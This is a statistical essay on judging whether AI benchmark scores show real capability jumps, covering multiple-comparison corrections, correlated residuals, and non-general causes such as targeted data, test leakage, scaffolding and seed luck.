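Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) pointed out in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that the two error rates are equal when there are no real effects, since every flag is then false. In the 300-metric example, if no metric had really jumped, either method at 5 percent would leave 19 releases out of 20 with no flags. The two rates differ once some metrics have really jumped. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an analyst who wants a list of metrics worth a second look and can accept a few false flags. Someone about to announce that a particular ability has jumped needs the stricter standard.

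The choice of correction can determine which results count as significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested all 36 correlations among nine benchmark scores across 16 models. Six of these linked a new score called Recovery to existing benchmarks. Three of the six were significant at the 5 percent level without correction. The same three were significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but none were under Holm.

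A stricter cutoff also misses more real jumps. If scatter is normally distributed and its size is known, the Bonferroni cutoff for 300 metrics is 3.6 standard deviations, so a real jump of 3 standard deviations on a single metric would go unflagged nearly three times out of four. With only eight earlier scores, the cutoff rises to 7.3 prediction errors. In the earlier example, where the trend predicted 60 percent, the new model would need to score about 79 percent to be flagged, compared with a little over 66 percent when that benchmark was the only one tested. Few benchmarks with such short histories could pass, which is a good reason not to judge general ability by any single metric.

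### Comparisons that nobody counts

All three procedures require the total number of tests, which is usually larger than the number of published results. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between adjacent ones. It corrects for all 36 possible pairs, because a comparison that was made but not reported could still have produced a false alarm. In a search for jumps, most of the uncounted comparisons come from choices about how to measure a jump.

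Where to start the trend is one such choice. In the earlier example, a line through all eight past scores puts the ninth model three months early. Starting at the second model puts it just over two months early, and starting at the fifth puts it more than four and a half months early. An analyst could plausibly defend each start date, for example by citing a change in training methods around that time.

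Allowing the trend to bend produces more false jumps. An analyst who suspects an acceleration may try every possible breakpoint, the date at which the slope is allowed to change, and keep the one that fits best. The statistician Davies worked out how this search affects a test for a single bend. Grosso and colleagues report that a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent has an actual rate of 20.8 percent if it ignores the search.

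Selecting which metrics to report can mislead readers even more. Lin and Lin's table of published scores is only 10.3 percent full, with an average of about 15 scores per configuration out of a possible 148. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) likewise found that developers of robotics and spatial reasoning models report hand-picked sets of benchmarks that barely overlap. Many of the gaps don't reflect selective reporting, since old benchmarks saturate and new ones did not exist when older models came out. But if a developer ran 100 independent benchmarks on a model with no real jump and published only the 15 scores furthest above trend, all 15 would be above trend, by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations. To a reader, this would look like a broad jump. AI Impacts' search for past technological jumps had a milder version of this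 problem.

The model's variants and the scoring setup add more choices. A single release may come in several sizes and reasoning-effort levels, and testers can vary the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the limit on output length. Lin and Lin identified 38 benchmarks whose published scores came from conflicting protocols. Even with no jump, the best of four independent variants would average one standard deviation above trend. Real variants share most of their errors, so the inflation is smaller, but it always raises the score. If all these choices together amount to four independent tries per metric, the expected number of false alarms in the 300-metric example rises from 3 to about 12.

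### The look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists have dealt with this problem for more than half a century. They often search for a new particle by looking for a bump in a graph, without knowing where along the horizontal axis it should appear. The local p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a bump at least as striking as the observed one at the same place. The global p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce such a bump anywhere in the search range. Physicists call the difference between the two p-values the look-elsewhere effect, and the ratio of global to local the trial factor. In the 300-metric example, the trial factor for a very small p-value is close to 300.

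When the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson in 2012, the signal had a local p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, equivalent to 5.9 standard deviations. Allowing for the whole range of masses searched multiplied the p-value by about 100 and reduced the significance to 5.1 standard deviations.

A graph has no natural number of separate places to look, so physicists have to estimate one. Gross and Vitells, in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010), derived a formula for the usual case:

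trial factor ≈ 1 + 𝒩 × √(π/2) × Z

Here Z is the local significance in standard deviations and 𝒩 is the effective number of independent regions, roughly the search range divided by the width of a bump. In their example, 𝒩 was about 5.6, so the trial factor is 22 for a bump of 3 standard deviations and 36 for one of 5. A search over breakpoints is similar because neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so a hundred candidate dates count as far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

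Physicists customarily require 5 standard deviations for a discovery because of their experience with chance bumps. In 1968 the physicist Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough that several would reach 4 standard deviations and hundreds would reach 3 by chance alone. He added that an experimenter's favourable choices can enlarge a modest bump, and that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm". A program called GAME tested how well physicists could judge by eye. It hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it picked two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one. An analyst who sees an obvious kink in a capability chart could run the same test by hiding the chart among others simulated from a trend with no kink.

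No formula determines how wide "elsewhere" should be. Grosso and colleagues note that a graduate student may count only the range of one analysis, while the head of the laboratory could reasonably count every analysis in the building. They recommend that researchers report the global p-value and state what they searched. Similarly, a reader who sees the most striking AI chart of the month, from any tester and on any model, needs a larger correction than the tester who produced it by running 20 benchmarks on one model.

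### The garden of forking paths

An analyst who runs only one test can still have a multiple-comparisons problem if the details of that test depend on the data. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*. A p-value depends on what would have happened if the data had come out differently, so it has to account for the other tests the researcher would then have run. This problem is harder to notice than running many tests and reporting the best, which most researchers know to avoid.

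In their invented example, a researcher expects political party to affect scores on a mathematics test differently depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. The researcher could explain the effect if it appeared only in men, and could find another explanation if it appeared only in women. The researcher may run just one test and sincerely believe it was the obvious choice, but any of the others would have seemed just as obvious if the data had favored it.

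Gelman and Loken apply this to the psychologist Bem, who reported that students could foresee the position of erotic pictures but not of other pictures. Bem replied that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier research, not from exploring the data. Gelman and Loken accept that account of the motive, but they argue that a general hypothesis about foresight is compatible with many specific results, including worse-than-chance performance on the same pictures, and that Bem could have counted any of them as support.

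"This model is a leap in reasoning" is a similarly flexible hypothesis, because a rise in scores on mathematics, puzzles, science questions or long programming tasks would support it. An analyst who sees the mathematics score and then tests mathematics has run only one test, but could have run a different one if another score had risen. Writing down the metrics, start date, model variant and scoring setup before the release guards against this. Gelman and Loken also say the problem matters less when real differences are large and measurement error is small. If a score goes from 5 to 90 percent on a thousand sound questions, the choice of test can't plausibly account for the rise, although the S-shaped score curve still might.

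### Why the largest jumps shrink

Picking out the largest jumps exaggerates their size as well as their significance. Each residual is a real departure from trend plus an error, and the largest residuals tend to come from metrics where the error happened to be positive. The error in a new measurement is as likely to be negative as positive, so the jump usually shrinks.

In the 300-metric example the shrinkage is complete. The best metric averages 2.9 standard deviations above trend and, if the whole residual was fresh measurement error, would average zero on the second attempt. When some of the jumps are real, the expected shrinkage depends on how widely the real jumps vary compared with the errors. If both are roughly normal and centred on zero,

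expected real jump = residual × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the real jumps across metrics and σ is that of the errors. Suppose real jumps vary by 3 points and errors by 4. The fraction is then 9/25, and a metric 10 points above trend has an expected real jump of 3.6 points.

Reporting only the jumps that pass a threshold exaggerates the small ones. If a metric's real jump equals one standard deviation of its error, the measured jump passes the 2.33 threshold only 9 percent of the time. When it does pass, it averages 2.8 standard deviations, so people who learn of the jump because it was flagged will, on average, think it is nearly three times its real size.

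The second measurement should use new questions of the same kind. Nguyen and Fithian found that models mostly either can or can't do a given task, so repeating the same questions reproduces most of the original error. New questions still leave one error in place, because a trend line that was too low the first time is still too low. For open-ended searches in physics, Grosso and colleagues recommend flagging anything above 3 standard deviations after allowing for the search, then testing that specific anomaly on fresh data against the full 5. An AI tester could do much the same, with looser thresholds, by writing a second set of questions for each flagged ability.

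### Scores correlate far more than residuals

So far we have assumed that the 300 residuals are independent, but real residuals are correlated. Only the correlation between residuals matters for judging a jump, and high correlations between benchmark scores overstate it, because scores that rise over time correlate even when nothing else connects them. For example, if two benchmarks each gain 5 points per release and have unrelated scatter of 2 points, their scores over eight releases will correlate at about 0.97, while their residuals will correlate at zero on average.

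In two studies, the correlation between benchmarks fell after analysts adjusted for a shared factor. Navasardyan and Davtyan examined 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic skills and found an average rank correlation of 0.487. When they removed the influence of each model's general ability, estimated from nine unrelated benchmarks, the average fell to 0.250. The drop was smaller in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), where the average correlation among the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after an adjustment for model size. Size is a cruder measure of ability, so more of the shared factor probably remained.

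*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of −0.24 among five benchmarks after their general factor is removed, with seven of the ten correlations negative. That average is not very surprising, because the general factor came from the same five benchmarks. If five equally correlated scores have their own average removed, the remainders must correlate at −1/4. The correlation of +0.53 that remained between a test of school mathematics and a test of short programs is more informative. Some benchmarks evidently share something narrower than general ability.

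Jumps consist of residuals from a trend over time, which none of these studies measured. Removing general ability also removes part of any broad jump, so the correlation between trend residuals could well be higher than 0.25. A value of 0.2 is reasonable and fairly cautious for the example.

### One common shock and 300 separate noises

The simplest model of correlated residuals gives each release one shared deviation from trend. Dey and Bhandari (2021), in *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal*, use this structure to study the Bonferroni correction. For metric i,

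rᵢ = √ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ

where rᵢ is the residual in standard deviations, c is the common shock, eᵢ is noise specific to the metric, and ρ is the correlation between any two residuals. Both c and eᵢ follow a standard normal distribution. With ρ = 0.2, the common shock accounts for a fifth of each residual's variance, and a shock of +1 raises every metric by 0.45 of its own standard deviation.

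That is too little to notice on any one metric, but it greatly changes the number of flags. A metric passes the 2.33 threshold when its own noise exceeds (2.33 − 0.45c)/0.89. The table shows how many of the 300 metrics pass on average.

| Common shock c, in standard deviations | Metrics flagged at the 1 percent threshold |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1.4 |
| +1 | 5 |
| +2 | 16 |
| +3 | 41 |

Over many releases, the average is still 3 false alarms, as with independent metrics, because each metric still has a 1 percent chance of one. But the false alarms come in bunches, so about a third of releases produce none, compared with 5 percent if the metrics were independent, and a few produce dozens.

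The common shock also limits what the average of all the metrics can reveal. The variance of an average of n equally correlated residuals is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, so n of them carry as much information about a general shift as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For n = 300 and ρ = 0.2 that is 300/60.8, or about 5. Adding metrics barely helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 5. The specific noise averages away and the common shock does not. With 300 independent metrics the average residual would have a standard deviation of 0.06, and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation across the board would be unmistakable. Here the average has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the same shift would be lost in the normal variation between releases.

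The opening example, an 8-point rise on all ten invented metrics, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, ten metrics are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones, so the rise is one and a half standard deviations instead of two and a half.

The effective number of about 5 holds for only one purpose. For the chance of at least one flag, the 300 correlated metrics behave like roughly 110 independent ones, because most of the noise in each metric is not shared with the others. An analyst who looks for the most extreme metric therefore still needs nearly the full correction. Dey and Bhandari prove that with any fixed positive correlation, Bonferroni's actual family-wise error rate approaches zero as the number of tests grows. But at 300 metrics and a correlation of 0.2, it has only fallen from 5 percent to about 4.

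### What a cluster of flags can mean

Suppose a new model sets off 16 flags among the 300 metrics. If the metrics were independent and on trend, the chance of 16 or more flags would be about one in ten million, and an analyst who assumed independence would report a historic break. Under the common-shock model, a shock of at least +2, enough to produce about 16 flags, occurs once in 44 releases. The cluster is still good evidence that something moved many metrics together, but much weaker evidence that the cause was unusual.

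The flags also don't show why the metrics moved. The common shock stands for anything that shifts many metrics in the same release, such as a real gain in ability, a higher output limit, better tools around the model, a more lenient automatic grader, or training data that contains the questions from several benchmarks. Each would produce the same pattern of 16 flags and 284 mostly positive residuals. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low, which is a small example of a shift in the opposite direction. If a developer made the same mistake when testing one release and fixed it for the next, scores would rise on every affected benchmark with no change in the model.

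Some clusters appear simply because several metrics are near-duplicates. Navasardyan and Davtyan note that Google's report on one robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, includes four benchmarks of pointing to a location in an image. An improvement in that skill would raise all four scores and look like four separate jumps. Two of the pointing benchmarks in Navasardyan and Davtyan's own set rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.86. When they merged that pair and one other, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places in the overall ranking. Lin and Lin give a benchmark less weight the more closely its description resembles those of others. When they listed some benchmarks several times, models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under theirs.

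A cluster of flags only on near-duplicate metrics is consistent with a narrow jump. Flags spread across unrelated abilities could reflect either a broad jump or a change in testing, and distinguishing between these requires other evidence, such as the previous model's scores under the new test conditions.

### Shuffling whole releases

The common-shock model needs a value for ρ and treats all pairs of metrics as equally related. An analyst can avoid both by using past releases to see how the metrics move together. The idea comes from the statisticians Westfall and Young, and *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) sets out the steps.

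In its original setting, the method uses a table with a row for each subject, such as a patient, and a column for each measurement. The researcher shuffles the labels that say which patients are ill, keeping each patient's measurements together, then recalculates every p-value and records the smallest. After many repetitions, the cutoff is set at the value that the smallest p-value falls below in just 5 percent of shuffles. Because each row stays intact, measurements that normally move together still do so in the shuffled data, and the cutoff adjusts for the overlap. If 300 metrics consisted of 30 groups of ten exact copies, the cutoff would be near 0.05/30, while the Bonferroni cutoff would be 0.05/300, which is ten times stricter for no benefit.

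For AI models, the rows are releases and the columns are residuals on each metric. The analyst treats each past release in turn as if it were the new one, refits the trends without it, and records the largest residual and the number of flags. The new model's figures can then be compared fairly with these. If past releases often produced a dozen flags at once, 16 is not unusual, even if it would be unlikely were the metrics independent. The comparison also includes the effects of ordinary changes in testing that accompanied those releases.

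Meinshausen and colleagues prove that when there are very many tests, no method that applies a single cutoff to all of them and controls the family-wise error rate can find appreciably more real effects than the Westfall–Young permutation method. Their proof assumes that dependence stays within fairly small groups of tests, so it does not cover a shock that affects all 300 metrics. The method still controls false alarms in that case, provided the releases would be interchangeable without a jump. That is a strong condition for AI, since one developer's successive models are related and the scatter on a benchmark shrinks as it saturates.

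The greater difficulty is that there are too few releases. With eight past releases and one new one, the new model can at best rank first out of nine, and chance alone would put it there 11 percent of the time. Lowering that to 5 percent takes 19 earlier releases, or nearly five years at one every three months, and hardly any benchmark stays useful that long. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 99. Pooling several developers supplies more releases, but their models differ in more than timing. About nine-tenths of Lin and Lin's table is also empty, so few releases have complete rows to shuffle.

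Resampling the questions does not solve this problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven ways of correcting p-values, including Westfall and Young's, for tests in which several models answer the same items. Such methods can account for the overlap between comparisons and show whether one model would beat another on a different draw of items. But they cannot show how far a typical release departs from trend, because every draw involves the same few models. An analyst with eight past releases has only eight common shocks to learn from, however many metrics the table contains.

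## Why one ability can leap while others do not

A jump can be far too large to be due to chance and still be weak evidence of a change in general ability. For example, a developer may have added training data for one skill, or a benchmark's questions may have leaked into the training data. Some of these causes give a model a real new ability, while others change only its score. They tend to leave different patterns across metrics, so an analyst can often tell them apart, although one release may combine several.

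### Training data for one skill

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and it gets better at whatever the collection contains more of. If a developer adds a lot of one kind of text, the related ability can jump at the next release while unrelated abilities stay on trend.

Chess is a well-known case. In 2023 programmers noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that simply continues a piece of text, could play from a written list of moves. One of them had the model play 150 games against the chess program Stockfish and estimated its Elo rating at about 1800, the level of a good club player. GPT-4 was better at most other things but much worse at chess. More than a year later Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, observed that no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. Willison's explanation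 was that, according to an OpenAI paper, the company had included written-out chess games in GPT-4's training data, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher.

That would explain the gap between OpenAI and its competitors, though nobody ran a controlled comparison. It does not explain why GPT-4 played worse than the older model. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) provides cleaner evidence that data alone can produce the ability. Karvonen trained small models from scratch on chess games. One of them, with only 50 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), played at about 1300 Elo within a day, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal. Its training data contained no ordinary prose, so its chess skill did not come from general ability.

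If a jump came from targeted data, the gain should shrink sharply on tasks that differ from that data. A tester could check a jump in chess by shuffling the starting position. A model that had learned mainly from ordinary games would probably lose much of its strength, while one that had become better at planning in general would keep more of it. Comparing models from different companies also helps, because developers rarely add the same data at the same time. If one company's models leap at a skill while equally strong models from other companies stay on trend, the leap probably came from something that company did for that skill.

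### Rewards for answers that a program can check

After this first stage, developers apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. This requires a way to score every attempt. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, and in programming, it can run the code against tests. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a research direction was worth choosing, since finding out may take months. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's mathematics and programming quickly while its other abilities improve more slowly.

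Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of the four metrics it examined had sped up relative to a straight trend from 2023 onward. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

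The fourth metric, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can grade that code as easily as any other, so checkable answers alone evidently don't guarantee faster progress. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, progress sped up on the tasks developers trained for, not on every task a program could grade. The evidence is thin, however, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

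METR's November 2026 update compared checkable work with work that requires judgment. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite behind METR's time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

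Those results measure the level of ability, and an ability at a low level can still be improving fast. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgment might be improving as fast as programming from a lower starting point. Nobody has a common scale for comparing the two rates, and Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to stay hard to establish.

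OpenAI's evidence is similarly ambiguous. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. But the original tasks were easier as well as more checkable, so either difference could explain the gap. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it limited its conclusion to "verifiable tasks", on which it called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1. That judgment rested mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

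Reinforcement learning can also make a narrow jump look broad. It tends to improve tasks that are easy to grade, and benchmark tasks tend to be easy to grade, so a large collection of benchmarks is likely to overrepresent the abilities it improves most. Ten mathematics and coding benchmarks could all jump for the same reason, without any improvement in legal advice or long-form writing. METR's suite has a version of this problem, and METR acknowledged in January that the trend in time horizons is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes.

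The faster pace may not last. A forum post on METR's January revision, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about 3.3 times a year at the older pace. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power. A developer that uses 1 percent of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without adding any computing power. Once the share reaches 50 percent, the developer can at most double it, and after that the amount can grow only as fast as the total. If that is right, the years of rapid growth are a long rise to a higher level, and forecasts that treat the acceleration as permanent will be too high. METR's finding in November that growth was still exponential does not settle whether the faster pace will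 last, because growth can slow and remain exponential.

### Leaked questions and practice on the test

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training may recall the answers. Suppose it could answer half the questions unaided, and 20 percent of all the questions leaked into its training data. If it recalls every leaked answer, it scores 60 percent instead of 50, because it would otherwise have missed half of the leaked questions. It would still score 50 percent on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Within the benchmark, the gain should be concentrated on questions that were public before the developer collected its training data.

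Developers can search training data directly for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The researchers looked for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks that meant the same thing in different words. The last step matters because a paraphrased question can give away the answer as effectively as an exact copy, but a search for identical text would miss it. The comparison covered only the tasks the researchers had assembled, so it could not detect leaks in the underlying model's earlier training data.

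Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that the developers of most models don't publish figures on how much of the test data the models trained on. Outsiders usually don't have the training data, so they can't measure the overlap directly. The practical alternative is to write new questions, which takes more work but doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

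A developer may train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions because a well-known benchmark uses that format, without including any of the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and do not regard it as cheating. But developers do it to different degrees, so a higher score can reflect more practice instead of a better model. Testing with new questions won't reveal the problem, because the practice helps on any question in the same format.

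One way to correct for differences in preparation is to fine-tune every model (train it a little further) on the same data for the task before testing. In a hypothetical case, an older model scores 40 percent and a newer one 55, but after identical fine-tuning they score 58 and 59. Preparation then explains 14 of the original 15 points, and the newer model's other advantages explain the remaining one.

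Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the correction to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Newer models had seemed to get more accuracy than older ones from the same computing power, but after the correction a single curve described both groups. Accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller scale, where uncorrected models had seemed unable to do the task at all.

The corrected score measures how good a model could be at the task after a standard amount of practice. That is what someone needs to know to judge whether a new training recipe has produced a stronger learner. A user who will rely on the model as released might reasonably prefer the uncorrected score, because it measures an ability the model really has, wherever that ability came from. The correction also requires fine-tuning each model, and outsiders often lack the access to do that with the leading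 ones.

### More tools, attempts or thinking time

Scores can also leap because testers let a model think for longer, try again after a failure, or use better scaffolding, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 41 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The real gain is usually smaller, since models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

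More generous test conditions, such as tools and extra attempts, help some abilities much more than others. A tool for running code helps with programming but not with judging the tone of a letter. Extra attempts help most when the model can check which one succeeded, for example by running tests on its code. More generous conditions can therefore produce the same cluster of gains in mathematics and programming as reinforcement learning does.

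Willison describes chess experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing the prompt. Dynomight included three examples of positions with legal replies and had the model repeat the entire game so far before choosing a move. The model already had much of the ability, but the usual chat format had hidden it. That probably explains part of GPT-4's poor showing too. If a tester had introduced the better prompt together with a new model, the chart would have shown a jump in chess, with no way to tell which change caused it.

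The arrival of reasoning models combined these causes on a larger scale. As Epoch AI notes, developers increased reinforcement learning, spent more computing power on each answer and had models write out their reasoning, all within the same few months. A trend line cannot separate changes that happened together. A tester who still has access to the previous model can do better by running both models under both sets of conditions, as in this invented example:

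| | Old test conditions | New test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 45% | 65% |

An announcement would report a gain of 25 points, from 40 to 65. The new conditions alone add 15 points, raising the previous model's score from 40 to 55. The new model alone adds 5, scoring 45 under the old conditions. The remaining 5 points appear only when the new model is tested under the new conditions, perhaps because it has learned to use the tools better. Those 5 points are a real improvement, but a user without the tools would not get them.

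### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2022 several researchers drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. On certain tasks, small models scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply beyond some size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes how one camp concluded that a model needs a certain scale before it can learn certain concepts. Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that most of these leaps were a "mirage" caused by the scoring.

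Their argument concerns tests that give credit only when the whole answer is right. Models write text in short chunks called tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability

p^L

The table shows what happens as p improves.

| Chance of getting each token right | 5-token answer fully right | 20-token answer fully right |
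|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Between the third row and the last, accuracy on single tokens rises by 9 points, and the score on 20-token answers rises by 70. The steep benchmarks described earlier show a similar effect, but here it comes from the length of the answers. Scores on tasks with long answers leap while scores on tasks with short answers improve gradually, even if the model's accuracy on each token has risen equally in both. An analyst can check for this effect by rescoring the same outputs with partial credit, or by measuring the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

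The original score is still valid even if partial credit is also measured. A program with one fatal error in 20 lines does not run, so a user who needs a working program benefits greatly when the success rate rises from 12 to 82 percent. The scoring argument only removes the reason to think that something changed abruptly inside the model.

The choice of metric also leaves some cases unexplained. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and co-authors found that 8 percent of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, stayed abrupt under other metrics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later showed that reported cases of emergence largely vanish after their correction for practice, including some that the choice of metric could not explain. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Snell and co-authors, in which some models acquired an emergent ability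 at a smaller scale after fine-tuning on the task. Small models may therefore have had the capacity but too few training examples. The dispute had by then moved from scoring to training data, and a jump with scale could look very much like a jump from targeted data.

### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Zhao and colleagues then challenged both camps' assumption that training a model of a given size with a given recipe produces the same result each time. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they rarely learn what result a different seed would have produced.

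Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to extend the method to longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed suddenly from failure to success. Depending on the seed, the same training recipe could produce a smooth curve or a sharp jump.

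Scoring the models with a continuous measure, based on each model's worst error on any token, instead of exact matching still produced two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. Both earlier camps were therefore partly right. Individual models had either learned the skill or not, but the size at which a single series of models leapt was largely a matter of luck. Some runs succeeded with only three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most did.

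Repeating full training runs is too expensive for large language models, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by retraining part of a small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its final attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they failed to produce a valid choice of answer. With 10 percent, some runs still failed this way, while the rest scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent MMLU questions, every run scored about 25 percent or better. A version of the model three times the size did so consistently with only 10 percent MMLU questions. The leap was mostly in the ability to answer in the required format, which fits the argument about practice on the test.

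The overall training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, formed a single smooth hump across the 80 seeds, with no such split. A developer watching only the loss could not have told which runs had learned the format.

Luck of this kind can lower a score as well as raise it. Suppose a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed one 5, and the chance of success is 30 percent for one generation of models and 50 percent for the next. Averaged over many seeds, the score rises from 30.5 to 47.5. But a developer who trains one model per generation has a 35 percent chance of seeing a leap from 5 to 90, and a 15 percent chance of seeing a collapse from 90 to 5. Otherwise the score stays the same. If lucky runs explain many of the jumps in a collection of metrics, some abilities should also drop sharply from one release to the next. Many leaps with no collapses suggest another cause,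 unless developers fix or discard the models that come out worse.

How much this matters for the largest models is uncertain. In most of these experiments, larger models learned the skill more reliably, so luck probably no longer affects whether a leading model learns familiar tasks. It may still matter for skills at the limit of what current models can learn, and new benchmarks concentrate on those skills. Developers also often build several releases on one original training run, so a lucky result in that run would carry over to later releases and look like lasting progress.

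### Sudden skills under a smooth average

A model's overall loss usually falls smoothly as developers add parameters and data, following a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way to reconcile this with sudden new abilities. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, which they call quanta. The network either has a given quantum or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful ones first, and usefulness falls off as a power law, so that the kth quantum is needed with frequency

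p_k ∝ k^−(1+α)

where α is a positive constant. If each missing quantum costs the same amount of loss whenever the text calls for it, a model that has learned the first n quanta still pays for all the rest:

remaining loss ∝ Σ p_k (for all k > n) ∝ n^−α

Models learn each quantum suddenly, but the total loss follows a smooth power law. With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000 quanta already learned, the next one reduces the remaining loss by a fraction of about α/n, or 0.01 percent. No one would notice that on a chart of the loss, but a benchmark that tests only that skill could go from near zero to near 100 percent. A benchmark that draws on hundreds of quanta would rise gradually. We can't infer from this whether a whole collection of benchmarks would too.

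Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on artificial datasets built from separate subtasks. The evidence from real language models is more tentative. They grouped a model's predictions by how training on each would change its parameters, assuming that predictions using the same skill call for similar changes. The groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law with the exponent implied by the model's loss curve. This supports the account, but rough power laws are fairly common, and other mechanisms could produce one.

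A later paper, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), keeps the general idea but revises the learning process. It derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a mathematical model of how data points cluster, instead of assuming it. In that model, however, networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, whereas Michaud and colleagues had networks learning them one after another. A skill would then build up over a stretch of training, and its benchmark score would rise steeply but not all at once.

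*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with more training steps. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum, the time to learn the nth is proportional to 1/p_n, or n^(1+α), so rarer skills take longer. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which the time to learn n skills is proportional to n when training uses certain adaptive methods, which adjust the size of each step. Rare skills are then learned sooner than their frequency suggests. The paper does not present the Domino model as a full description of scaling either.

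A developer can detect a suddenly acquired skill by testing the copies of the model that it saves during training. If the score jumps between two copies without an abrupt change in the loss, the data or the test conditions, the model has likely learned a new skill. Repeating the training run with other random seeds would show whether the timing was typical. Researchers also look inside networks for signs of a skill before it affects the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers such signs.

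### A check for each cause

Anyone with access to the models can run some of these checks. Other checks require the training data, the saved copies or the money to train again.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
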